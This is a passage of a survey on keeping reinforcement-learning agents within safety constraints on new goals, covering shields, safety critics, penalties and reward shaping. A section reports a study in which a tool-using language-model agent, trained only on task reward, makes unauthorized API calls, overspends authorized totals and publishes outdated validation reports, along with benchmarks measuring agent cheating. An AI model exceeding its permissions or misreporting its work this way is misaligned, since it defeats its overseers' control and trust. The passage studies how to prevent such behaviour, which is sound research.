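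For each state s, the designer calculates β(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from there:

β(s) = 1 if s is bad, and otherwise β(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The calculation starts with β = 0 everywhere except the bad states and repeats the formula until the values settle. If the rule must hold with certainty, the shield allows an action only when every state it can lead to has β = 0.

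Suppose the delivery robot is driving towards a canal. At each step it can raise its speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and it then moves forward by that many cells. From speed 3, the robot needs 2 + 1 = 3 free cells to stop. If it has five free cells ahead and brakes, it moves two cells and has three left, but needs only one more to stop. If it keeps its speed, it moves three cells and has only two left. It is not in the canal yet, but it will be two steps later even if it brakes at once. The shield therefore blocks "keep speed" while the robot can still stop.

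This calculation doesn't use an address. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent must cross a slippery grid to a goal without entering lava. The shield's rule concerns only the probability of ever entering lava, and the software computes the shield once, before training begins.

Where some risk is unavoidable, the designer can instead set a limit p on the probability of a violation over the whole trip. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that treats p as a budget and tracks how much remains. Suppose 0.10 remains, and a turn leads to a quiet street 80% of the time, where the lowest achievable risk β is 0.02, and otherwise to a busy street, where β is 0.30. The lowest achievable risk after the turn is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.076, which is below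 0.10, so the shield allows the turn. The robot needs a budget of at least 0.30 on the busy street, which leaves up to 0.05 for the quiet one. The budget can rise or fall from step to step, but its expected value never increases, so the probability of a violation over the trip is at most p.

### Why the guarantee survives a change of goal

The argument has four premises:

1. Which actions are safe depends on the dynamics and the rule, and not on the reward.
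2. The new goal changes neither the dynamics nor the rule.
3. The model is accurate wherever the new goal leads the robot.
4. The robot starts in a state that has a safe action.

If all four hold, the robot has a safe action at the first step. That action leads only to states that also have a safe action, and so on for the rest of the trip. This reasoning does not depend on the policy, so even a policy that acts at random will obey the rule. The guarantee therefore covers every goal in the family, which no sample of training goals could establish.

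It also covers trips of any length, because β already accounts for everything that could happen later.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a version of this result in which the shield uses only a simplified state. The delivery robot's simplified state could omit the address. Every policy that complies with the shield is safe, and under further conditions some compliant policy gets nearly as much reward as the best safe policy, whatever the reward function. One of these conditions is that the simplified history determines the full history. If only the address is omitted, this should hold for each address, because the address stays fixed during a trip.

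### How the premises can fail

The rule may depend on the goal. For example, a courier may have permission to enter only the building on the parcel's label. Safe actions then differ between goals, so the shield needs the goal as an input. The shield can still handle a new goal if the designer can state the rule for it, since the computer can recalculate β without training data for that goal.

A new goal can also change the dynamics. If the robot needs two steps to lower its speed by one when carrying a heavy parcel, stopping from speed 3 requires nine free cells instead of three. A shield computed for light parcels would allow the robot to get within five cells of the canal at speed 3, and the robot would then fall in however hard it braked.

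A change of goal is especially likely to expose errors in the model. Suppose the robot's map omits a canal in the east of town, and all the training addresses are in the west. The shielded robot could complete its training without a violation and still drive into the canal on its first trip east. Even a perfect map does not help if the shield's estimate of the robot's position is wrong.

Finally, the robot may start in a state with no safe action, for example at speed 4 with three free cells ahead. A new address mid-trip doesn't cause this problem, because a working shield has kept the robot in states from which it can stay safe. But a new rule can, because if the city closes a street while the robot is on it, the robot is already in violation.

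Even a perfect shield does not guarantee that the robot will reach its goal. If every route to an address is too dangerous, the robot will wait on the near bank of the canal indefinitely. It may also get stuck when a safe detour exists, because a policy trained without the shield can keep proposing the same blocked action. Training with the shield can help. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) reports fewer violations and better performance with a shield than without one, in Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse with service robots.

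### Checking safety during the trip

Computing β in advance for every street layout is usually impractical because the state would have to include every obstacle's position, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of obstacles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) checks only the robot's current situation.

The method uses a backup policy that can bring the robot to a safe resting state and keep it there. Before each action, the shield

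1. simulates the learned policy's action for one step;
2. simulates the backup policy from the resulting state for up to N steps;
3. allows the action if the backup policy reaches a resting state without a violation, and otherwise follows the backup policy for one step.

A car's backup policy might be to brake hard and stay stopped. The learned policy can resume as soon as its action passes the check again, so the car often slows down without stopping. Each decision takes at most about N steps of simulation.

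This shield works in layouts the robot has never seen, but it needs accurate sensors and a known, deterministic model of the dynamics. The robot must also start in a state from which the backup policy is safe. A weak backup policy means that fewer actions pass the shield's check, but it does not make the robot unsafe.

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move right while balancing a pole. The learned policy was trained on runs of 200 steps and was safe over that length with or without the shield. On runs of 1,000 steps without the shield, it let the pole tip too far, and almost none of the states it visited were safe. With the shield, every state was safe. When the shield could stabilize the pole but not recover from larger tilts, the cart was equally safe but hardly moved.

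The test shows that a shield can protect a policy that fails outside its training conditions. However, the test changed only the length of the run, not the obstacles or layout. The safety proof for the stabilizing controller also requires polynomial dynamics. Bastani therefore approximated the cart's equations, so the formal guarantee does not strictly apply to this test.

### Shields built from sampled transitions

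The designer often doesn't know the transition probabilities and has to estimate them. The obvious method is to treat observed frequencies as exact. If the robot takes a corner 100 times in a simulator and never skids, the estimated probability of a skid is zero, and the shield treats the corner as perfectly safe.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead calculate a range for each probability and plan for the worst case within it.

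1. They sample every action in every state many times.
2. For each possible transition, they compute a confidence interval. The intervals are wide enough that, with a chosen probability, all of them contain the true values at once.
3. They treat the dynamics as a game in which an adversary picks the most dangerous transition probabilities that the intervals allow, so the formula for β becomes a minimum over actions of a maximum over those probabilities.
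4. They build the shield from the resulting β.

Suppose the model has 1,000 possible transitions and the overall confidence is 95%. After 100 turns without a skid, the interval for the probability of a skid runs from zero to about 10%. After 10,000, the upper end is about 0.1%. The 3/n rule would give lower limits of 3% and 0.03% because it covers only one probability, whereas the intervals here must all hold at once.

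Sampling alone cannot prove that an unobserved transition is impossible. The method therefore needs either a list of the transitions that can occur or an assumed minimum probability for each one that exists. If the minimum is 1%, for example, enough turns without a skid show that skids do not happen at that corner.

If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that complies with the shield stays within the violation limit on the real task. Because the sampling covers every state and action, not just those the training goals required, the model should also be accurate on the way to a new goal. The 95% is the probability that all the intervals are correct, not the share of goals on which the rule holds. If one interval is wrong, the shield may be unsafe on every route through the affected state.

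The cost in reward depends partly on the safety margin κ, here the gap between p and the lowest violation probability that a policy can guarantee under the intervals. One term in the bound on lost reward is proportional to

ηH / (κ + ηH)

where η is the error in the learned transition probabilities and H limits how long, on average, it takes for the robot either to violate the rule or to become permanently safe. With η = 0.0001 and H = 50, this fraction is about 0.09 for a margin of 0.05, but 0.33 for a margin of 0.01. A small margin makes the bound on lost reward weaker, but it does not weaken the safety guarantee.

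The researchers compared their shields with shields based on observed frequencies in three environments (media streaming, a gridworld with bombs, and Pac-Man), using between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. The frequency-based shields often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields met the limit wherever the researchers could build them. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more data, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield built with perfect knowledge.

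Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, which was too few to detect small excesses over the limit. The experiments also kept each environment's task the same, so only the theorem supports the claim about new goals.

### Shields that adapt to hidden dynamics

Sampling in advance is not enough if friction changes from one trip to the next and the robot cannot observe it. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, estimate the dynamics during the trip. Their method uses a function encoder, which predicts the next state as a weighted sum of learned functions:

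predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

The functions g₁ to g_k come from earlier data on many combinations of friction, mass and other properties, and they stay fixed. A least-squares fit to the current episode's transitions sets the weights b₁ to b_k, so the model adapts to ice without retraining. The policy also receives these weights as inputs.

When the robot is close to an obstacle, the shield samples several candidate actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and subtracts a safety allowance of 2Γ from the predicted clearance. Γ estimates how large the prediction error could be, and the factor of two covers errors in the positions of both the robot and the obstacle. If the predicted clearance is 12 cm and Γ is 5 cm, 2 cm remain and the action passes. If ice makes the predictions less accurate and Γ rises to 7 cm, the action fails. The shield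 picks at random among the highest-scoring actions that pass. If none passes, it still picks the highest-scoring one.

The shield sets Γ by conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit for the next one. With a failure probability δ of 0.02 and 100 past errors, Γ is the 99th smallest error. The next error will exceed Γ at most 2% of the time if the errors are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Errors along a trip are not exchangeable, because the robot keeps moving into new situations. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version that adjusts to recent errors, and their theorem assumes it achieves the 2% rate. The shield applies no allowance during the first 100 steps of each episode because it needs that data to set Γ.

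(A shield that predicts blood glucose applies a similar idea to the simulated diabetes patients described earlier.)

### What the bound on the violation rate leaves open

The theorem limits the long-run share of time steps with a violation to

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

where ε̄ is the average probability that no action passes the filter. When no action passes, the theorem assumes the worst, a violation with probability 1. When at least one does, the violation probability is at most δ. Averaging the two cases gives δ(1 − ε̄) + ε̄, which equals the bound. With δ = 0.02 and ε̄ = 0.05, the bound is 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.069, or 6.9% of steps.

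The designer chooses δ but not ε̄. The theorem establishes only that ε̄ is between 0 and 1, and at ε̄ = 1 the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. The value of ε̄ also depends on the goal. The robot will lack a safe action more often if the address is in a narrow yard full of bollards than if it is on a wide street, and slippery ground increases ε̄ further by increasing Γ. So even if ε̄ is low on the training goals, it may be higher for a new one.

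Even a small risk per step can become large over a long trip. If each step independently has a probability p of a violation, the probability of at least one violation in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Risk per step | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

So even if a safe action is always available, δ = 0.02 allows violations on 87% of 100-step trips. The share is smaller if violations cluster on a few trips, but the theorem does not guarantee this. To keep the violation rate per trip at 0.10 without assuming clustering, the designer would need a per-step risk of at most 0.1%. By contrast, the robust shield's violation budget covers the whole trip.

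### Testing the adaptive shield outside its training range

Kwon and colleagues tested the method with two simulated robots, Point and Car, on four tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button, pushing an object and driving in a circle. Each episode had its own gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction. The scaling factors for these properties ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training. In testing, they fell outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and there were more obstacles. The competing methods received the true values, while the new method had to infer the dynamics.

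The full method combines the shield with a training penalty on actions with high expected cost. On the unfamiliar dynamics, it consistently achieved fairly high rewards and low violation rates. Constrained Policy Optimization and Sauté also had low violation rates but earned lower rewards, and the other methods' results varied widely. The shield and the penalty each performed well alone, but less consistently than together.

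Results from the training range make it less clear how much the shield itself contributes. The full method had a lower violation rate than its base algorithm in six of the eight combinations of robot and task with 5 candidate actions per decision, four with 10, two with 20 and seven with 50. If the shield were reliably removing dangerous actions, more candidates should have helped. Kwon and colleagues attribute the lack of a pattern to randomness in the sampling and large prediction errors. Another possible cause is that choosing the best-scoring actions favours those whose danger the model underestimates.

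With a different base algorithm, the violation rate for Point driving in a circle fell from 13.4% of steps to between 2.0% and 4.3%. But the training penalty alone reduced it to as little as 2.2%, so the shield seems to have added little on this task. Most of the full method's violation rates on these tasks were between 0.5% and 3% of steps, even though the cost limit was zero.

### Safety critics trained on one task

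Sometimes the designer can recognize a failure, such as a fallen robot, but has no model that predicts it. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train a neural network called the safety critic to estimate the probability of future failure after each action. The critic first learns on a task where failures do little harm. The agent then learns a new task while the critic blocks any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold.

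The critic gives less weight to failures further in the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a failure that is certain to happen in 30 steps counts as a risk of only 4%, so a shield with a 5% threshold would allow the action. The estimated risk will rise above the threshold as the failure gets closer, but by then it may be too late for the agent to avoid it.

The safety proof assumes that

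- the critic's estimates are exact for the states and actions it has experienced;
- every possible transition into a failure has a probability above the threshold;
- the pretraining data cover every state and action that occurs on the new task;
- every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

Srinivasan and colleagues do not impose these assumptions in their experiments. A new goal is most likely to break the coverage assumption, because it can lead the agent to places where the critic has no data. The critic also estimates the risk of continuing to act as the agent did in pretraining, within the limits set by the critic. An agent with a new goal may act differently, and its true risk may be higher than that estimate. A shield computed from a model does not have this problem, because it uses β, the lowest risk that any policy can achieve, which does not depend on the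 goal.

The experiments used harder versions of the pretraining tasks. A simulated four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second, then learned to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, roughly a third as often as a robot without the critic. In a navigation task with lava pits, the fall rate was 1%. A simulated hand had to turn a cube further than in pretraining. It dropped the cube less often with this method than with any other, but an agent without safety measures performed the task better. The agents kept training on the new tasks, so these results measure safety during learning, not in zero-shot use.

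### A safety policy that does not receive the goal

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, train a safety policy only to bring the robot back to a stable state. This policy never receives a goal, so its risk estimates do not depend on one. Its critics estimate how long the recovery will take and how close to failure the robot will come during it, based on the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. A separate goal-conditioned policy then learns to reach goals, and the safety policy takes over when these estimates become too high.

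The reasoning is that balance works the same way everywhere, so a robot that knows how to recover in one place can safely explore other places. Like the shield argument, this reasoning assumes that the dynamics do not depend on the goal. The researchers offer no formal guarantee, because a guarantee would require strong assumptions about the dynamics and a nearly perfect safety policy.

The method was tested on a cart balancing a pole and on a simulated drone, with target positions drawn at random. Both machines fail if they do nothing, so stopping is not a safe fallback. The worst of 12 cart runs had 27 failures in 500,000 training steps. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so at most 2.7% of that run's episodes failed. Drone runs had at most 7 failures in a million steps, or 0.35% of episodes, and some runs on each machine had none.

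The cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a method that ignored safety. The safety policy kept the cart away from the ends of the track, where some goals were, because leaving the track counts as a failure. A more cautious switching rule eliminated failures in every run but left most goals out of reach. The drone succeeded almost as often as it did without the safety policy, though its success rate varied more between runs.

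The best switching rule for the cart worked poorly for the drone, so a designer has to tune the rule for each machine, preferably in simulation. Safety also depended heavily on pretraining. One safety policy had no failures in any of the three cart runs that used it, while another had more than 25. Every cart failure happened after the safety policy had taken over, and in a typical case its critics disagreed strongly beforehand. That suggests the policy had too little experience of those states, a gap in coverage that a new goal can also expose.

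*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) addresses this weakness by testing the shielded system as a whole. It trains a backup policy and a safety critic in simulation, uses them to shield further training in more realistic environments, and then calculates a PAC-Bayes bound on performance and safety in unseen environments. The bound holds even if the critic is inaccurate. But like other PAC-Bayes bounds, it applies only to the average across environments from the same distribution, whereas a shield with a correct model protects the robot on every goal.

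## Fixed penalties and reward shaping

A fixed penalty affects only training, unlike a shield, which checks the robot's actions whenever it is in use. After training, nothing prevents the policy from violating the constraint on a new goal. Designers often call such a penalty "reward shaping", but they also use that name for two other methods, which affect the constraint differently. A learned penalty also applies when a trained model judges that the agent is getting close to a violation. Potential-based shaping rewards progress without changing which policy is best.

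### Potential-based shaping

An agent that earns a reward only on reaching its goal learns slowly, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), shows how this can go wrong with the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per step and earns 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back earn −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 in total, so riding back and forth forever is worth more than arriving. In a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes, a simulated bicycle similarly circled its starting point.

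Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each step's reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back loses the 3 that a step forward gained, and the round trip earns −2. Over a whole trip the added rewards are

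(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. (Final states need a potential of zero, so that nothing is left over at the end.) The sum depends only on where the trip starts. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other change can make a different policy optimal in some task.

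For the same reason, potential-based shaping cannot enforce a constraint that the optimal policy breaks. Suppose the designer gives the delivery robot's alley a potential of −20. With no discounting, the robot loses 20 when it enters the alley and gets 20 back when it leaves, so the alley is still worth 10 and the boulevard 6. The same is true for every address, including those not seen in training.

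Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. A designer can therefore use a penalty to determine which policy is best and a potential to help the agent find it.

### How large a fixed penalty has to be

Suppose training subtracts λ from the reward of any trip that includes a violation. Let V_s be the highest reward of any violating trip and V_c the highest reward of any compliant one. The penalty lowers the best violating reward to V_s − λ and leaves V_c unchanged, so compliance is the better choice exactly when

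λ > V_s − V_c

Shen (2026) states this condition for language-model agents in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*. In the following example, a penalty of 1 is large enough for the training goals but too small for a held-out goal.

| | Best compliant reward | Best violating reward | Gap | Best violating reward after a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training goals | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Held-out goal | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

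On the training goals, complying earns 0.6 more than violating the constraint. On the held-out goal, a violation still earns 0.8 after the penalty, compared with 0.5 for the best compliant trip. No amount of training on the original goals would reveal this. *MC-CPO* (2026), a paper on tutoring software, likewise argues that harmful behaviour can remain optimal if the reward for student engagement outweighs the penalty. A Lagrange multiplier has a similar weakness, since its final value also comes from the training goals.

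A penalty above the threshold rules out one cause of violations, a training objective that favours them. The threshold does not predict what a trained network will do on the held-out goal, because the network receives no reward or penalty at test time. The network may have learned simply to avoid violations, in which case it would comply even with a gap of 1.3. It may also fail to recognize a violation in unfamiliar surroundings and break the rule when the gap is only 0.4.

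The penalty λ has to be larger when a shortcut only sometimes leads to a violation. If the probability of a violation is q, the average penalty is λq, so λ has to exceed the shortcut's gain divided by q. For a shortcut that gains 0.4, λ has to exceed 4 if it causes a collision on one trip in ten, and 400 if it causes one on one trip in a thousand.

This threshold applies when no violations are allowed. When the budget is above zero, the scalarization fallacy applies. With the alley and the boulevard, the best feasible mixture tied for first place at a penalty of 10, but Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which the correct solution doesn't tie for first place at any penalty. The task amounts to minimizing cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5, so the solution is x = π/6. With a penalty of c per unit of sin x, the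 best choice is π/2 if c is below 1, 0 if c is above 1, and either if c is exactly 1.

### Penalties that work on one task and fail on another

Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it takes repeated training runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe a case in which it took seven runs to get within one percentage point of the target, a network with half of its parameters switched off. They add that penalties rarely transfer across problems because their effect depends on the scale of the reward and the cost, whereas a limit such as "at most 25%" means the same thing in every problem.

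*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) tested the same penalties on six simulated robots, whose average motor torque had to stay below 25%. The table gives torque and reward for four of them. The last column shows results with a multiplier adjusted during training.

| Robot | No penalty | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 100 | Adjusted multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
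| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 30.5%, 119.4 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 16.7%, 957.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

A penalty of 0.1 worked well for Ant, left Swimmer and Humanoid over the limit, and reduced HalfCheetah's reward to about zero. The paper's explanation is that tasks with higher rewards need larger penalties. This fits the threshold argument but doesn't account for Swimmer, which had the lowest reward and still exceeded the limit. Humanoid stayed over the limit even at a penalty of 100. A robot that applies no torque always stays within the limit, so training must have failed to find a good policy for the penalized reward.

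Small changes in the penalty can also matter. Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty of 1, it violated the safety constraint heavily, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) likewise found no penalty that worked well on all five of its simulated control tasks.

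All these experiments trained a new policy for each task, so they do not measure zero-shot violations. They show that a penalty tuned on one task may be wrong for another, even if the agent can train on the new task.

### Very large penalties

An obvious remedy is a penalty large enough for any goal the agent could receive. Designers can sometimes calculate one if the rewards have known bounds. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) do this for deterministic dynamics in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. Their agent receives a penalty of C at every step after a violation, forever. They assume that a violation happens within H steps of becoming unavoidable.

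1. An agent that takes an unsafe action can earn at most r_max per step for H steps, and then pays C per step.
2. An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min per step forever.
3. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that staying safe is always better if C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 if the violation follows within 10 steps, 1.7 if it can take 100 steps, and 151 if it can take 500. The penalty has to grow with the delay because discounting gives later violations less weight.

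Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance. In their setting, a violation ends the episode, and a safe policy is one that makes violations as unlikely as possible. For rewards whose range includes zero, the penalty must exceed

(r_max − r_min) × D / K

where D is the longest expected episode length under any policy that eventually finishes. K, which they call controllability, is the smallest difference in the probability of avoiding a violation between any two policies, measured from the state where they differ most. Choosing a less safe policy can gain at most (r_max − r_min) × D in reward, and it raises the probability of a violation by at least K, so this is the gap divided by q again. With rewards between −0.1 and 1, D = 20 and K = 0.5, the penalty has to be above 44. If two policies differ in safety by only 0.001, it rises to 22,000.

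Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, but in their own four-state example a smaller penalty was sometimes enough to keep it safe.

Both formulas cover every reward function within the bounds, so they apply to held-out goals as long as the dynamics and the unsafe states stay the same. The stochastic version also requires D and K to stay the same, and a new goal may change them if it ends the episode somewhere else. The shield argument has similar premises. But a shield blocks unsafe actions from any policy, while a large penalty guarantees only that the optimal policy is safe, and training may not find that policy.

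Large penalties also make learning harder. Suppose a delivery robot that still drives almost at random completes 1% of its trips, for a reward of 1, and has a collision on 5%. With a penalty of 44, driving earns an average reward of 0.01 − 2.2 = −2.19 per trip and staying parked earns 0, so the robot may learn to stay parked before it learns to drive. At this stage, driving earns more than staying parked only if the penalty is below 0.2. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* describes the same problem, and HalfCheetah's reward of about zero is consistent with it. In a small grid with lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that agents took longer to learn with larger penalties and failed more often with smaller ones.

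They therefore let the agent estimate the penalty as it learns, from the difference between its highest and lowest estimates of future reward. This treats K as 1. In a Safety Gym task where any collision ended the episode, the method had far fewer failures than Constrained Policy Optimization and a Lagrangian method, though it earned less reward. The agents were trained and tested on the same task, so the result does not show that an estimated penalty is large enough for a new goal.

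### Learned extra costs

A collision cost is zero until the robot hits something, so it gives no warning. A learned extra cost is higher in situations that tend to come before a violation. Achiam and colleagues used an early version in 2017, adding the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps to the original cost. This almost completely corrected for the violations caused by their algorithm's approximations.

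In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) add a cost wherever the agent's model is uncertain, much as SPiDR does where its simulators disagree. They prove a similar guarantee for tasks with finitely many states, but the extra cost it requires is usually far too large to use. With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.99, 95% confidence and 1,000 samples of every state-action pair, the guarantee requires adding about 36 to the cost of each step, when the true cost is at most 1. In practice, they add a smaller cost and adjust its scale after each episode according to the measured cost. They found that a fixed scale can perform poorly, partly because different tasks need different scales. The adjustment needs cost measurements from the new task, which a zero-shot agent does not have.

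He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, asked whether an extra cost learned in one environment would help in others. They had noticed that Constrained Policy Optimization and a Lagrangian method still caused violations in Safety Gym with a budget of zero. Their remedy was an evolutionary search:

1. Create 50 small networks at random. Each has 41 parameters and turns the robot's distance readings for hazards into an extra cost.
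2. Train agents with both algorithms on each extra cost, and count the real violations.
3. Keep the best 10%, make random changes to them, and repeat.

The search used a single environment, where a simple robot drives to a goal among hazards. He et al. then reused the best network in environments with another task, another kind of obstacle and other robots. Only the agents trained with it reached zero violations there. The exception was a four-legged robot trained with Constrained Policy Optimization, which learned nothing useful with or without the extra cost. The extra cost also reduced reward.

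These tests transferred only the extra cost, and every agent learned its policy from scratch in its new environment. The transfer probably worked because the network receives only distances to hazards and no information about the goal. The network adds a cost when the robot is next to a hazard, which has the same effect as a wider safety distance. Tripling the size of the hazards by hand also eliminated violations, but the agents earned less reward. He et al. caution that their network depends on features of Safety Gym and that other algorithms might need a more conservative one.

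One failed attempt by He and colleagues illustrates the limits of potential-based shaping. They defined the cost of each step as the reduction in the robot's distance to the nearest hazard. Without discounting, these costs add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, regardless of the path. A robot could therefore drive through a hazard and out the other side at no net cost. Neither algorithm eliminated violations, and they attribute this to the negative costs, which let a robot offset an approach by moving away later.

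### Language-model agents and profitable violations

Shen tests a fixed penalty on Qwen3.5-4B, an AI agent with about four billion parameters that reads its rules in plain language and works through software tools. Its instructions state what it is authorized to do, but the tools let it do more. In one family of tasks (API), the agent completes jobs by computing locally or calling an external service, with a limit on authorized calls. In another (Allocation), it distributes resources over several periods within an authorized total. In a third (Validation), it repairs an artifact, such as a piece of software, and publishes evidence that the repair meets the current checks, but it could also publish an outdated report.

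The agent can complete every conflict task without a violation, but in each task some violation earns more reward than any compliant strategy. Shen verifies both properties by running a compliant solution and a violating one through the same tools the agent uses. A violation counts as profitable if its reward exceeds the highest reward compliance could earn, or a proven upper limit on that reward.

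Shen compares the untrained model with two trained versions. Task-only training rewards only task performance. Penalized training subtracts 1 from the reward if the agent violated a rule at any point, even if it later corrected the problem. A second violation in the same task doesn't increase the penalty.

Task-only training made violations far more common. On Validation, profitable violations rose from 1 in 48 attempts to all 48, while the agent did less real repair work. On API, the agent did more real work, partly by making unauthorized calls. Even when conflict tasks made up only 25% of the training mix, profitable violations on API reached 97.9% after 128 updates.

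In the main comparison, the agents attempted each of 24 API tasks twice under restricted permission and twice under expanded permission. The scoring and everything else stayed the same.

| API tasks | Untrained | Task-only | Penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion, restricted | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Any violation, restricted | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violations, restricted | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
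| Real work, restricted | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Real work, expanded | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

When its permission expanded, the penalized agent used the extra allowance lawfully in 93.8% of attempts and did nearly as much work as the task-only agent, so it was not simply avoiding external calls. Training did not include a separate limit for each account. Under that rule, the penalized agent committed profitable violations in 3 of 96 attempts, compared with 15 for the untrained model and 75 for the task-only agent.

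Shen then tested the agents on other kinds of task. The trained agents in the first two rows below had practised only on Validation, and those in the last two only on Allocation and API.

| Test | Untrained | Task-only | Penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation: profitable violations | 32.3% | 45.2% | 27.4% |
| Allocation: any violation | 62.9% | 74.2% | 62.9% |
| Changing evidence rules: safe completion | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
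| Changing evidence rules and permissions: safe completion | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |

The Allocation results look encouraging compared with task-only training, but much less so compared with the untrained model. Penalized training reduced profitable violations by only about five percentage points from the untrained rate and did not reduce violations overall. Most of its advantage over task-only training arose because task-only training increased violations.

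The test with changing evidence rules is much stronger evidence of transfer. In these tasks, the agent prepares a release, but the owner changes the validation rule after a report has passed, and a later review changes the terms of approval. The finished work is still correct, but the agent has to renew the report and the approval before publishing. Penalized training raised safe completion 22 points above the untrained model's rate, although the agent had never practised this kind of task. All three agents completed the work itself, so testing only the output would have shown no difference between them. When permission to use an outside vendor also changed during the task, the penalized agent still failed to complete it safely in 44% of attempts.

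These results do not show what happens when a new task has a gap larger than the penalty. The task rewards Shen reports lie between 0 and 1, and if all the task rewards do, no gap can exceed 1. In one example, a violation earned 0.91 and the best compliant strategy earned 0.87, a gap of 0.04. The violations that remained after penalized training were therefore probably failures of learning or generalization, and a larger penalty might not have prevented them.

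A penalty was also less effective once the agent had learned to break the rules. Shen took an agent trained only on the task and continued training it, either with or without the penalty. The agent still violated a rule in 34 of 48 API attempts with the penalty, compared with 44 without it.

Violations can also transfer to new tasks. On 25 tasks selected from an outside benchmark of games, automatic checks flagged cheating in 32% of the untrained model's attempts and 68% of a task-only agent's. Shen gives no result for penalized training on these tasks. Shen also cites *BAITBENCH* and *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, both from 2026, which measure how often existing agents take shortcuts but do not train them to stop.

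The samples are small. By the 3/n rule, no profitable violations in 48 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as about 6%. The agents attempted each of 24 tasks twice, so if both attempts at a task tend to have the same outcome, the limit is closer to 12%. Each comparison also used only one trained agent of each kind. Shen's confidence interval for a smaller set of Allocation tasks reflects variation between tasks, but not between training runs.

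All the main experiments used the same four-billion-parameter model. Shen suggests that stronger models may start out safer but could also learn subtler violations in more complex work. Shen does not test whether the effect of task-only training grows with model size.

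## Tests on held-out goals, layouts, rules and dynamics

Most experiments train and test constrained agents on the same task. Fewer test the trained policy in situations held out from training and measure both reward and violations. The held-out part may be the dynamics, the layout, the size and number of forbidden regions, or the rule itself.

### New dynamics

Kwon and colleagues' diabetes benchmark covers type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one, each in children, adolescents and adults. In each group, they used the eight algorithms to train policies on one simulated patient, then tested them on nine others with different insulin sensitivity and absorption rates, which the policies could not observe.

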